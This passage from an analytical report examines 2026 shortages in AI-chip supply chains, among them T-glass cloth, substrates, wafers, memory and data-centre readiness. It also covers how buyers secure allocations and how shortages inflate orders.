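Nittobo has nonetheless enlarged its plans. In September 2025, it planned to spend 15 billion yen on expansion, according to Wang and Strom's *Nittobo to triple T-Glass cloth capacity by 2027*. By August 2026, it had committed 80 billion yen to semiconductor materials in Japan and Taiwan, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B*. It then expected to have three times as much capacity in the year to March 2029 as in the year to March 2026. The date for tripling seems to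 have slipped, but the earlier plan may have covered only the company's Fukushima site. Nittobo's president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said that "even this expansion will not be enough".

In November Nittobo added another 20 billion yen (about $127 million) and raised its capacity target to 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029, according to *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026). By the usual Japanese convention, fiscal 2029 ends in March 2030. The new target therefore adds capacity mainly in the final year and will not help buyers who need cloth in 2027.

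TSMC's advanced packaging capacity would more than triple in two years at its planned growth rate. Nittobo needs three years to triple its output of T-glass cloth, and each new generation of package uses more of the cloth. The comparison is rough, since AI processors use only part of the cloth and could take a larger share from other products. But it supports Hayashi's view that the planned expansion is too small.

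Nittobo's 80 billion yen is less than a sixth of what Ibiden alone plans to spend on substrates, so money was probably not the main obstacle. In August, DIGITIMES listed the technical obstacles: developing the recipe for the glass, melting it and drawing it into fibres, weaving extremely thin cloth, and passing customers' tests. New equipment adds usable supply only after its yield has risen and customers have approved the cloth.

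Rivals face the same hurdles. Taiwan Glass, Nan Ya and Fulltech were moving into high-end cloth, and DIGITIMES reported that a second group of suppliers was forming. It had also reported in April that Japan's Asahi Kasei was entering the market for AI chip materials to challenge Nittobo.

Accelerators, network switches, server processors and the main chips in phones all need low-expansion cloth for their substrates. An executive at a board maker told Nikkei that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's premium cloth for 2026. New phones with AI features were also raising demand for thin cloth faster than expected, and Apple reportedly sent executives to Japan to negotiate for a share. Nittobo also makes low-loss cloth for server boards, so one company's investment decisions affect the supply of both substrates and circuit boards.

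Like TSMC, Nittobo was charging less than a desperate buyer might pay. In August it said it had largely finished its planned price rises for T-glass and had no plans for more, although high energy costs might change that. It would therefore keep allocating the cloth by negotiation, which favored large customers that could book a year ahead.

### Board lead times at the end of 2026

Ramachandran's six-month figure is for transceiver boards in March 2026. Later reports give prices and capacity plans for the materials, but no waiting times for finished boards. Still, they make a return to six weeks by December unlikely. In June, Wang expected the shortage of low-expansion and low-loss cloth to last through 2027. Kingboard raised prices in August, and Nittobo was still enlarging its capacity plans in November. Wallstreetcn had also expected no relief for the boards before 2027.

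The wait may have shortened by December, because a module maker that began testing a new supplier in March could have finished by autumn, and board makers had had nine months to add machines. A wait of several months is still the safer assumption, but there is too little evidence to say whether it was closer to three months or nine.

### Broadcom's substrate plant in Singapore

On Broadcom's earnings call on 2 September 2026, an analyst asked Tan which other supply constraints affected the company's forecasts. Tan named sites and power for data centres, then advanced silicon, then substrates, which he described as "even deeper than that", and then memory, according to Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Broadcom was building its own substrate capacity in Singapore with a partner because of problems with substrates. Tan said the plant would start operating in fiscal 2027 and would address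 "a key part of our supply bottlenecks".

In March Broadcom had told investors that it had secured its substrates through 2028. The two statements are compatible if "secured" means enough for its sales forecasts. On the September call Tan repeated that the company had the supply to reach $115 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2027, but said customers wanted more. Substrates were one reason it could not promise a higher figure.

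Tan did not name the partner. It was almost certainly Toppan, whose joint venture with Broadcom, Advanced Substrate Technologies (AST), opened a factory in Singapore on 29 September. Evertiq's *Broadcom and TOPPAN JV opens FC-BGA substrate plant in Singapore* (2026) reports that the factory has about 95,000 square metres of space and will make large substrates with many layers for AI processors and network chips. Broadcom is Toppan's largest customer for FC-BGA substrates. The dates also match, since AST aims to start high-value manufacturing by late 2026 and Broadcom's fiscal 2027 began in early November.

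Kawwas said AST had brought the factory into operation three months early, giving "vital relief" to an industry short of substrates. The target date for starting production has hardly changed, though the factory may have opened early. When AST broke ground in 2024, EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, said production would start at the end of 2026.

The relief will also be gradual. AST has not published its capacity. Sun Media's *新加坡首座高階晶片基板廠啟用* (2026) says that yields of high-end substrates are usually below 70 per cent while a factory is starting up, but it cites no source. According to the trade magazine PCD&F, the plan was to spend 50 billion yen at first, most of it from Toppan, and 100 billion in total as demand grew, possibly with Broadcom's help in the later stages. The new factory also does not add to the supply of T-glass. If AST buys its cloth from Nittobo, as most of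 the industry does, it will compete with other substrate makers for the same limited output.

### The Powertech venture

Broadcom is planning another joint venture in Singapore, with Powertech, a Taiwanese company that packages and tests chips for other companies. Powertech's board approved the venture in July 2026, with a planned investment of $400 million, according to Han (2026), in *Powertech and Broadcom expand AI ASIC push with US$400M Singapore FOPLP venture*.

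A reader of TrendForce's *Broadcom Targets $115B AI Revenue in FY27, Nearly 2X FY26* (2026) could easily mistake Powertech for Tan's unnamed partner. The article describes the Powertech venture directly after Tan's remarks about a substrate plant, and says the venture will develop wiring technology for "advanced package substrates".

The dates rule this out. TrendForce's *Powertech Bets NT$70B on World’s First Panel-Level AI Chip Packaging in 2027* (2026), citing Nikkei, says the Powertech line should begin production around 2028, after Broadcom's fiscal 2027 ends. Kawwas told analysts in September that the substrate plant would go into production shortly, and a venture that a board approved in July could hardly have had a factory ready by the autumn.

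The products differ too. Focus Taiwan's *Powertech plans joint venture with Broadcom in Singapore* (2026) describes the venture's purpose as developing a way to assemble chips on large panels. Han (2026), in *Powertech bets on AMD FOPLP mass production in 2027*, reported that Powertech said its work with Broadcom concerned redistribution layers, which are thin layers of wiring that spread a chip's closely spaced contacts over a wider area. These layers do part of the work of an interposer, so the venture is closer to an alternative to CoWoS than to a second AST.

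The Singapore line may not reduce the need for substrates at all. Powertech is preparing a method in Taiwan that joins the processor and memory on a panel and then mounts the finished module on a conventional ABF substrate. If the Singapore line works the same way, every package it makes will need a substrate from AST or one of its competitors.

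## How buyers secure scarce supply, and why orders can overstate demand

Broadcom helped build a factory in Singapore to get a scarce part, but most buyers compete for the output of existing factories, and the highest bidder does not always win. TSMC and Nittobo both charged less in 2026 than their most eager customers would probably have paid, so they had to use something other than price to decide which orders to fill. Buyers tried to improve their chances with deposits, longer contracts and money for new production capacity.

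### Who bears the risk

Allocation by the supplier requires the smallest commitment from the buyer. The supplier compares its orders with its expected output and tells each customer how much it will get, as Lumentum did with its laser chips. If a customer's sales fall, it can order less next time, which leaves the supplier with idle machines. During a shortage, though, the customer has no right to more than the supplier offers.

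A deposit or a minimum-purchase contract moves some of the risk to the buyer. Suppose a company wants 10,000 wafers a year for three years at $20,000 each, and its needs halve after the first year. Over the next two years it needs 10,000 fewer wafers, which would have cost $200 million.

| Arrangement | What the buyer pays for wafers it does not need | Sales the supplier loses |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation, no commitment | nothing | $200 million |
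| Non-refundable deposit of 20 per cent | $40 million | $160 million |
| Contract to pay for every wafer | $200 million | nothing |

The supplier might sell the spare wafers to someone else, but in a slump its other customers are probably cutting their orders too. A deposit is also in effect a loan to the supplier, so if the supplier fails, the buyer can lose both the parts and the money.

Long contracts were becoming more common in 2026. Ramachandran spoke of agreements lasting three to four years, and Samsung, which makes memory chips and runs a foundry, was moving to contracts of three to five years. Memory makers have traditionally renegotiated prices every few months, so buyers paid high prices in a shortage and low prices in a glut. A buyer that signs for five years gets a more certain supply but may miss out on some cheap memory in the next glut.

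Even a five-year contract is short compared with the life of a factory. By Wei's estimates, a TSMC fab takes three to five years to build and bring to full output. A contract of that length signed when construction starts can expire just as the fab reaches full production, and the supplier bears the risk from then on. A contract may also protect the supplier less than its wording suggests, because a supplier that hopes to make the customer's next product has a reason to let the customer delay or cancel rather than insist on payment.

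Buyers take on the most risk when they pay for the plant. Toppan provided most of the initial funding for the Singapore substrate factory, so Broadcom shares the risk with it. AT&S, by contrast, said customers' commitments would finance all of its expansion in Malaysia.

The most ambitious case is Terafab, a chip-making complex that Elon Musk's companies plan to build in Texas. ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026) reports that TSMC said in October it was open to working with the project. In 张's transcript of the October call, Wei says the two sides were discussing whether TSMC could use Terafab's capacity and that TSMC would have to run the factory. They had not settled the terms. If Musk's companies owned the fab and TSMC only operated it, the owners would bear most of the cost if it stood empty.

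### Broadcom's supply through 2028

On 4 March 2026 Tan told analysts that Broadcom had reserved all the advanced wafers, HBM and substrates it expected to need until the end of 2028. Ramachandran gave his warning 20 days later. TrendForce cited both statements and took Tan's as a further sign of scarcity, since Broadcom had felt it necessary to book so far ahead.

A buyer can get all the supply it planned for even when the industry is short. Suppose a foundry can make 100,000 wafers in a quarter, its customers want 140,000, and one of them has a contract for the 20,000 it wants. That customer gets its full order, and the others share the remaining 80,000, which is 67 per cent of the 120,000 they want. If there were no contract and every order were cut in proportion, each customer would get 71 per cent. The contract shifts one buyer's part of the shortage onto the others without adding any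 supply.

Tan's list also left out lasers and transceiver boards, two of the three things Ramachandran said were short. Even if Broadcom received every wafer it had reserved, module makers that couldn't get boards might still delay their orders for its DSPs.

A contract also does not bring delivery forward, because it covers a set quantity in a set period, based on what the buyer expected to need when it signed. If Google had asked Broadcom in April 2026 for 10 per cent more TPUs by the summer, wafers reserved for 2027 would not have helped. TSMC's lines were full, and a wafer started that month would not have left the fab until about July.

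Broadcom's results suggest that it received the supply it had reserved. The company forecast $16 billion of AI semiconductor revenue for the quarter that ended in early August, according to BTW Media, and reported $16.7 billion. Those figures don't show how much more it would have sold with more parts, and Tan said in September that customers wanted more.

Secured supply is also not guaranteed. According to BTW Media, Broadcom warns in its quarterly filing that TSMC could give its capacity to others or raise prices, and that suppliers of memory and other materials could ration them or take longer to deliver. American companies routinely list such risks, so the warning does not mean that Broadcom expected them. But neither Broadcom nor TSMC has published the terms of their agreement, so outsiders cannot tell what TSMC would owe Broadcom for a late wafer.

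They also cannot tell what Broadcom would owe for wafers it no longer wanted. That matters more to Broadcom than to Nvidia, which can offer cancelled GPUs to another buyer. If OpenAI, for example, needed fewer of its custom accelerators, Broadcom could not sell the surplus to Google. Unless its customers have made equally firm promises to Broadcom, reserving capacity through 2028 also puts Broadcom at risk if they scale back their plans.

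### Does TSMC have favourites?

On TSMC's April call, Wei said that although capacity was tight, "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". Equal treatment is hard to define. If TSMC cut every order by the same percentage, the companies that ordered most aggressively would do best. If it allocated wafers by past purchases, Apple would keep its supply and a new AI company would get almost none.

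In July Wei said TSMC was working with customers to allocate wafers in a way that balanced the ratio of ordinary processors (CPUs), GPUs and XPUs. This is sensible, since an accelerator is of little use without a CPU to supply it with work. But it means TSMC forms its own view of which products the industry needs, and some customers make only one kind.

SemiAnalysis's charge that TSMC acts as a "kingmaker" rests mainly on the shift of N3 wafers from phones to AI, which larger AI orders could also explain. On the July call, Jim Fontanelli, an analyst at Arete Research, said TSMC appeared to depend on its five largest customers more than ever before. Wei replied that many new companies were entering AI and that some were growing very fast. TSMC may have favoured its biggest buyers, or those buyers may have grown fastest.

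Customers' behaviour is only slightly more informative. Nvidia was pressing for more wafers, and analysts said several American companies were talking to Samsung and Intel. In April Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan suggested that customers were leaving mainly because TSMC's capacity was tight. Customers who go elsewhere evidently got less than they wanted from TSMC, but nearly all its other customers did too. TSMC does not publish how much each customer orders or receives, so outsiders cannot properly test Wei's claim.

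### Has TSMC held its prices down?

Wei said in April that TSMC does not change its prices dramatically, and in July he ruled out a sudden rise of four or five times. TSMC's gross margin (the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs) is consistent with this. It rose from 62.3 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 67.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. If TSMC had quadrupled its prices while its costs stayed the same, the margin would have gone above 90 per cent. With costs unchanged, a price rise of about 17 per cent would explain the whole increase, but TSMC credited most of it to lower costs and fuller fabs.

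Taiwanese press reports in late 2025 said TSMC planned to raise prices for advanced nodes by between 3 and 10 per cent in 2026. TSMC did not confirm the increases, but rises of that size would be consistent with its margins.

Analysts mostly wondered why TSMC was not charging more. In April Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked whether its profits fully reflected its value. In July Hariharan pointed out that memory makers had overtaken TSMC as the most profitable chip manufacturers. Wei joked that he was jealous of one memory company's 86 per cent gross margin.

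His explanation, that customers could not survive a fourfold price rise, is more convincing for phones than for AI. Suppose an N3 wafer costs $20,000 and yields either 580 phone processors or enough dies for 25 accelerators, as in the earlier examples. A fourfold rise would add $103 to the cost of each phone processor, which could wipe out the profit on it, and $2,400 to the cost of each accelerator. If an accelerator sells for $30,000, the increase is 8 per cent of its price, and a buyer who cannot get enough accelerators would probably pay it.

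TSMC therefore seems to have charged its AI customers less than it could have. It had commercial reasons to do so. A customer that felt cheated could not move a design to Samsung this year, but it could choose Samsung for a chip it planned to sell in 2030, when the fabs TSMC was building would still need customers.

In October, 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* reported that Wei said prices would vary with the place of manufacture and the technology. That would let TSMC recover the higher cost of its American fabs and charge more for nodes where it has no serious rival. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cited unnamed people in the supply chain who thought TSMC had become more open about its bargaining power, though some of them may be customers in the middle of negotiations. TSMC still expected a gross margin of 65 to 67 per cent in the last quarter,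 which is not consistent with a sudden large price rise.

### How a shortage inflates orders

A supplier that does not raise prices as high as buyers would pay has to judge demand from its orders, and a shortage makes those orders misleading. This can happen even when every buyer is honest.

Suppose a transceiver maker uses 10,000 circuit boards a week, and boards arrive six weeks after it orders them. It needs to have 60,000 on order at all times. If the lead time rises to 26 weeks, roughly the increase Ramachandran described, it needs 260,000. It therefore orders an extra 200,000 boards, although it uses no more than before. If it spreads those extra orders over ten weeks, the board maker receives orders for 30,000 a week instead of 10,000 and could easily conclude that demand has tripled.

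Suppose the board maker expands and the lead time falls back to six weeks. The transceiver maker again needs only 60,000 boards on order and has 200,000 too many, so it can stop ordering for 20 weeks. Its weekly orders have gone from 10,000 to 30,000 to zero, while it has used 10,000 boards every week.

Nervous buyers make the swing bigger. The transceiver maker might place its full order with each of two board makers, planning to take whichever boards come first and cancel the rest. The board makers would then have orders for a total of 520,000 boards, almost nine times the original 60,000. The transceiver maker might also keep more stock in case the next shortage is worse.

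Rationing gives buyers another reason to exaggerate their orders. Suppose two customers each need 75,000 wafers from a foundry that can make 100,000 and cuts all orders by the same percentage. If both order what they need, each gets 50,000. If one doubles its order to 150,000, it gets about 67,000 and the other gets about 33,000. The second customer therefore doubles its own order next time. Each then gets 50,000 again, but the foundry sees demand for 300,000 wafers instead of 150,000, so the shortfall appears to be 200,000 when it is really 50,000.

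Economists noticed this long before the chip industry existed. Thomas Mitchell's *Competitive Illusion as a Cause of Business Cycles* (1924) described retailers who ordered more than they wanted because they had received only part of their previous order. Managers at Procter & Gamble gave the problem its modern name, the bullwhip effect, after seeing orders for nappies swing widely although babies used them at a steady rate. The name refers to the way small changes in shop sales cause larger changes in orders closer to the factory.

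*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, by Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang (1997), is the standard analysis of the effect. It showed that the effect can arise even when every company acts rationally, and traced it to four causes. Companies forecast from the orders they receive instead of from final sales, exaggerate their orders when suppliers ration, combine small orders into large ones, and stock up when prices are low. A companion article for managers by the same researchers described shortages of memory chips in the 1980s, when computer makers placed duplicate orders with several suppliers and cancelled the ones they did not need.

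Suppliers can remove the incentive to exaggerate by changing how they share out scarce goods. In *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999), Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere identified some rules that do this. One is to offer every customer an equal share, then divide whatever small customers don't want among the others. A large customer gains nothing by asking for more, since its share does not depend on its order. But this rule would offer a start-up as many wafers as Nvidia. Cachon and Lariviere also proved that no rule that makes buyers honest can maximise the buyers' total profits.

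The effect is probably weaker for wafers than for boards or lasers. A company can't order the same N3 chip from TSMC and Samsung without designing it twice, so duplicate orders are expensive. Transceivers follow common standards and contain parts from several makers, so buyers can duplicate those orders more easily, but only among suppliers whose parts they have already approved. Part of the rise in board orders behind the six-month wait in March may therefore have been temporary, but no public figures show how much.

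### The glut after the 2020–2022 shortage

The last chip shortage ended in a glut. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people bought more computers and phones, carmakers cancelled chip orders and then wanted them back, and waiting times lengthened for almost every kind of chip. Many manufacturers responded by ordering further ahead and holding more stock. When sales of computers and phones fell in 2022, manufacturers used up that stock before buying more chips.

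Worldwide chip sales fell from $574 billion in 2022 to $527 billion in 2023, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group. Memory makers suffered most. Micron's revenue roughly halved in its 2023 financial year, and the company lost $5.8 billion. Nvidia, which had paid some suppliers in advance to reserve capacity, took charges of about $1.3 billion in mid-2022, mostly for inventory it no longer expected to sell. TSMC's revenue in US dollars fell by about 9 per cent in 2023. The company also postponed a planned 7-nanometre fab in Kaohsiung and later used the site for N2 instead.

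Inflated orders explain only part of this. People who had bought a laptop in 2020 did not need another in 2022, and higher inflation left them with less to spend. Car chips also stayed scarce after the shortage of computer chips had ended. But the extra stock deepened the fall, because orders had to drop below final sales until companies had used it up.

Firmer contracts may not prevent another surplus. Buyers that must pay for everything they order have less reason to place duplicate orders, so orders in 2026 may be more reliable. But a buyer that overestimates its needs must take the chips instead of cancelling the order. The supplier's revenue holds up for longer, while the surplus builds up in the buyer's warehouse, where the supplier can't easily see it.

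### How TSMC checks what customers tell it

In July, Wei said he believed that every customer told him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Chief executives have to be aggressive, so each one forecasts success.

Chip designers can forecast their own sales honestly and still order too much in total. Suppose a cloud company plans to buy a million accelerators, and Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom each have good reason to expect half of the order. If each reserves wafers for 500,000, TSMC receives orders for 1.5 million accelerators, even though none of the three exaggerated its forecast or placed duplicate orders.

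Wei said in April that TSMC double-checks demand with the cloud companies that buy from its customers, which can expose this kind of overlap. TSMC also compares its customers' total forecasts with its own estimate of the whole market. By July it was checking the data centres, including their buildings, locations and racks, so that its chips would not end up in inventory. In October Wei said TSMC had also sent its own teams to check construction and power supply in the United States. In 张's transcript, Wei calls the feedback good and says the cloud companies were well prepared.

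Others had found less progress. *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026), from the research firm TechInsights, cited an April Bloomberg report that up to half of the American data centres planned for 2026 might be delayed or cancelled. TechInsights also counted more than 200 gigawatts of announced data centres worldwide but expected only a little over 100 to open within five years. The Russian technology site ServerNews, in an October article on TSMC's inspections, cited a June report that builders had started work on only half of the American data centres due to open in 2026.

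Both accounts could be accurate. Many announced projects belong to developers who have neither customers nor a power connection, while TSMC's chips go mainly to a few very large companies that planned their power years ahead. But Wei did not say how many sites his teams had visited or how many they had found unsatisfactory. The cloud companies also had good reason to impress a supplier that was rationing wafers.

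Site visits help prevent double counting, because an inspector will count a building once even if three chip companies include it in their forecasts. They can also reveal that a project is still an empty field a few months before its chips are due. If an accelerator needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a one-gigawatt site holds about 670,000 of them. Making that many takes about 27,000 N3 wafers on the earlier example's assumptions, which is less than a week of TSMC's output on Wedbush's estimate. TSMC could find other buyers for those wafers easily enough if one site ran late.

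A problem that affects many sites at once would be much more serious, and inspectors are less likely to find it by looking at buildings. Lenders might withdraw, for example, or AI companies might earn less than expected. Owners could then order fewer chips for their next buildings, even if every current building was on schedule and had power connected.

TSMC also has to decide whether to build fabs long before anyone can inspect the data centres that will use the chips. In October it announced another N3 fab in Tainan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028 and will presumably run for many years. Builders have not started most of the data centres that will need its output in 2030, so TSMC can judge that demand only from customers' plans and its own forecast.

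TSMC tried something similar in the last shortage. Mark Liu, then its chairman, told *Time* in 2021 that more chips were going into factories than were coming out in finished products, so someone had to be stockpiling them. He had his staff work out which customers really needed chips. TSMC's revenue still fell two years later, even though it had correctly seen that customers were stockpiling.

There was less sign of hoarding in 2026. When Chiam and colleagues looked for computing power to rent in March, even Nvidia's older accelerators were fully booked, which would be unlikely if buyers were leaving new ones in warehouses. But this was evidence about accelerators already in use, not about new orders, which kept growing. In October, Wei said that customers were still raising their forecasts and that he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, according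 to Zheng.

TSMC also protects itself by building less capacity than its customers ask for. Huang said in April that revenue would keep growing faster than capital expenditure if the company did its job properly. Building less limits the damage to TSMC if the forecasts prove too high, but customers will wait longer for their chips if the forecasts are right.

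## Memory, data centres and capital as other possible limits

TSMC's caution holds back AI computing only if wafers are the industry's main shortage, as Ramachandran assumed in saying that TSMC's limits had "choked the supply chain". A working system also needs memory, optical links, a data centre with power, and financing, and during 2026 people in the industry named each of these as the main obstacle.

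### Which shortage sets the total

The number of systems an industry can complete in a month is the smallest of several ratios:

working systems = min(S₁/a₁, S₂/a₂, …, Sₙ/aₙ)

Here S is the month's supply of one input, a is the amount each system needs, and n is the number of inputs. The example assumes that each system has 225 accelerators. As in the earlier examples, it also assumes that an N3 wafer supplies processors for 25 accelerators, a CoWoS wafer holds nine interposers, and each accelerator needs eight HBM stacks and six transceivers. The monthly supplies in the table are invented.

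| Input | Monthly supply | Needed per system | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers | 900 | 9 | 100 systems |
| CoWoS wafers | 2,250 | 25 | 90 systems |
| HBM stacks | 171,000 | 1,800 | 95 systems |
| Transceivers | 108,000 | 1,350 | 80 systems |

The industry completes 80 systems, and it would still complete 80 if TSMC made 50 per cent more N3 wafers. If transceiver makers raised output by 25 per cent, they could supply 100 systems, but the industry would complete only 90 because packaging would then be the limit.

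The formula leaves out stockpiles. In the example, TSMC packages accelerators for ten more systems a month than the industry can connect, so after six months there are spare accelerators for 60 systems. If transceiver makers could then supply enough for 110 systems a month, the industry would complete 110 a month for three months and then fall back to 90, the most that the packaging lines can support.

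The formula also treats each system's needs as fixed, although engineers can change them. If operators used copper between the accelerators and their first switches, each accelerator would need four transceivers instead of six. The same 108,000 transceivers would then be enough for 120 systems, and output would rise to 90 without more lasers. Buyers can also switch products. Blackwell accelerators, for example, do not need N3 wafers, so a company that can use Blackwell avoids that shortage. Finally, the formula pools supplies that different companies own. If one company has wafers but lacks transceivers, and another has transceivers but lacks wafers, together they complete fewer systems than the formula gives.

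Stockpiles are one way to test Ramachandran's claim. If wafers alone were holding back the industry in March, unused memory, lasers and boards should have been piling up, but suppliers of all three were reporting shortages. This may be partly because suppliers match their capacity to the supply of other parts. Chiam and colleagues wrote that TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it could not make. If every supplier plans that way, no part is plentiful, and a small change can make a different part the limit.

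The reported shortages of wafers and lasers were also similar in size. In July, analysts assumed that demand for N3 and newer nodes was 30 to 50 per cent above supply, which would mean customers were getting 67 to 77 per cent of the wafers they wanted. Lumentum's customers were getting a little under 70 per cent of the lasers they needed. Neither figure is precise, and duplicate orders probably inflate demand for lasers more than demand for wafers, but the figures are not evidence that wafers were much scarcer. The evidence supports calling TSMC a bottleneck in 2026, but it is too weak to show that TSMC was the only important one.

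### How the named bottleneck has moved since 2023

In September 2023, TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said that the shortage of AI chips was really a shortage of CoWoS packaging, which he expected to last about a year and a half. By April 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that GPUs had become easier to get and that energy would be the next constraint. In autumn 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his biggest problem was power and buildings close to it, and that Microsoft could end up with chips it could not plug in.

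| Date | Who | Limit they named |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Liu, TSMC | Advanced packaging |
| April 2024 | Zuckerberg, Meta | Electricity |
| Autumn 2025 | Nadella, Microsoft | Power and finished buildings |
| January 2026 | Cloud companies, according to Wei | TSMC's silicon |
| 12 March 2026 | Chiam and colleagues | N3 wafers, with memory next |
| 24 March 2026 | Ramachandran, Broadcom | TSMC's capacity, lasers, transceiver boards |
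| July 2026 | Wei, TSMC | Packaging, and wafers too |
| 2 September 2026 | Hock Tan, Broadcom | Sites and power, then silicon, substrates and memory |
| 12 October 2026 | Hock Tan and Lip-Bu Tan, Intel | Capital |

The limits did shift to some extent. TSMC increased its packaging capacity several times over after 2023, and Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS in March 2026 as tight but easing. Yet four months later Wei said that packaging was limiting his customers' growth, so one limit has not simply replaced another.

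Microsoft's Satya Nadella reported a shortage of power only a few months before cloud companies told TSMC's C.C. Wei that power was not a problem. Microsoft may have been worse off than the others, or the cloud companies may have told Wei what was most likely to get them more chips. The accounts also depend on each speaker's business, since a chip maker hears about chip shortages, while a company that builds data centres also hears about transformer shortages.

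### Why memory became scarce

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones, laptops and servers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make over 90 per cent of the world's DRAM. EDB cites estimates that SK Hynix has 57 per cent of the HBM market and that the other two share the rest almost equally. All three can make HBM and ordinary DRAM from the same wafers and with much of the same equipment, so making more of one leaves less capacity for the other.

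Chiam and colleagues estimated that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio would approach four with HBM4, the generation that arrived in 2026. Copper columns through the HBM dies and many extra connections take up space. Stacking the dies wastes more wafer capacity, because one bad joint can ruin a whole stack, as it can a whole package.

If HBM needs three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, memory makers that move 10 of every 100 wafers to HBM lose 10 units of ordinary memory and gain 3.3 units of HBM. Total bit supply falls by almost 7 per cent. If HBM needed four times as many wafers per bit, supply would fall by 7.5 per cent. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM made up about 9 per cent of the DRAM bits that customers wanted in 2026. At three times as many wafers per bit, making that HBM would take about 22 per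 cent of the wafers.

Accelerators also need more memory with each generation. According to the same analysis, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra and Rubin each have 50 per cent more HBM than Blackwell, and Rubin Ultra will have about four times as much as Rubin. The processor that runs alongside Rubin has 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, up from 512 in its predecessor.

Early in 2026, according to EDB, the bank Nomura forecast that first-quarter prices would rise by 90 per cent for DRAM and 60 per cent for NAND, the flash memory that stores data when the power is off. It had previously forecast rises of 56 and 40 per cent. For the whole year, it expected prices of ordinary DRAM and NAND to rise by 176 and 146 per cent. By September, CRN was reporting that HP's finance chief expected memory costs to rise more slowly from then on, which suggests that they were still rising.

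High prices for ordinary memory made HBM harder to get. HBM used to earn memory makers better margins, which gave them a reason to move wafers to it. But customers buy HBM at prices agreed in advance, so when the price of ordinary DRAM rose sharply, its margins caught up with or overtook those on HBM. Chiam and colleagues concluded that accelerator makers would have to pay more than their existing contract prices to get extra HBM, most visibly in the negotiations for 2027. That would leave ordinary buyers with even less memory.

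Weak sales of phones and computers could free some capacity for HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25 per cent fall in shipments of consumer devices would release ordinary memory equal in bits to nearly 80 per cent of 2026 HBM demand. But HBM needs three times as much wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would meet only about 27 per cent of that demand, and memory makers would also need more machines to stack the HBM. The firm's main forecast was a fall of 10 to 15 per cent, which it thought memory makers had already included in their plans.

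Micron expected memory supply to stay tight beyond 2027, according to a June analysis by Visible Alpha (2026). Micron profits from high prices, and a forecast of scarcity encourages customers to sign long contracts. According to *브로드컴 CEO "AI 성장 걸림돌은 반도체 아닌 자본"* (박, 2026), Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, expected in October that shortages of AI chips would continue for two or three years, but he thought growth in memory might slow before growth in other chips.

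### Chips without a building to put them in

Before an accelerator can earn money, its operator needs a finished building (which the industry calls a shell), a cooling system, and either a grid connection or its own power plant. There is a separate wait for each. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that buyers of large power transformers in the United States were waiting about two and a half years. A spare 200 megawatts in one state is also of no use to a data centre in another unless the owner moves the accelerators there.

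Leaving accelerators idle is expensive because they lose value as better ones appear. If $35 billion of hardware loses its value evenly over five years, each idle month costs its owner about $580 million. A sensible buyer will therefore put off delivery when a building is late, even if the chips are ready.

On Broadcom's earnings call of 2 September 2026, Hock Tan responded to some analysts who thought the company's forecast was too low. "We can ship significantly more," he said, but he wondered whether customers would install the chips on time. He mentioned delays to data-centre shells and the shortage of memory, which Broadcom does not supply to its customers, according to CRN. He probably meant ordinary server memory, since Broadcom had already reserved HBM for its own products.

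Tan was confident that Broadcom would ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors over two years, roughly the sum of its forecasts for fiscal 2027 ($115 billion) and fiscal 2028 ($230 billion). But he said customers would not necessarily have all 30 gigawatts of the related computing capacity running by then. If they install the chips later than Broadcom ships them, Broadcom's revenue will overstate how much computing power is in use. Broadcom planned to deliver five gigawatts of TPUs to Anthropic in 2027, five times as much as in 2026, and thought Anthropic might take another ten in 2028. OpenAI's Jalapeno accelerator would account for 1.3 gigawatts in 2027.

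On the same call, however, Tan said that he would raise the outlook if Broadcom could secure more supply, which suggests that the company did not have plenty of chips to spare. Most likely, Broadcom had reserved somewhat more supply than its forecast required, but less than its customers were asking for. In that case, Tan kept his forecast down because data centres were not ready, but even if they had all been ready, the supply of wafers and substrates would have limited how far he could raise it.

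### What scarce computing costs AI companies

AI companies have said that they lose business when they run short of GPUs. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was out of GPUs and would have to offer its new model, GPT-4.5, to its highest-paying subscribers first. In January 2026 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that revenue at Azure, its cloud business, would have grown by more than 40 per cent, instead of 39, if she had given Azure all the GPUs that had recently come online. Because of the shortage, Microsoft had to divide them between Azure's customers and its own products and research.

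Chiam and colleagues reported that Anthropic had added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026 alone and believed it would have added more with more computing power, though outsiders cannot check how many customers it turned away. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it might not be able to obtain enough computing infrastructure. According to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report of 1 October, the company named Broadcom's decisions about prices and hardware as one possible cause.

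All these companies were also raising money or competing for customers, and a chip shortage is a flattering explanation for limited growth because it implies strong demand. But they backed the claim with very large commitments. Anthropic has promised to pay $125.2 billion to lease TPU capacity for five years, an average of about $25 billion a year.

### The Singapore panel of 12 October

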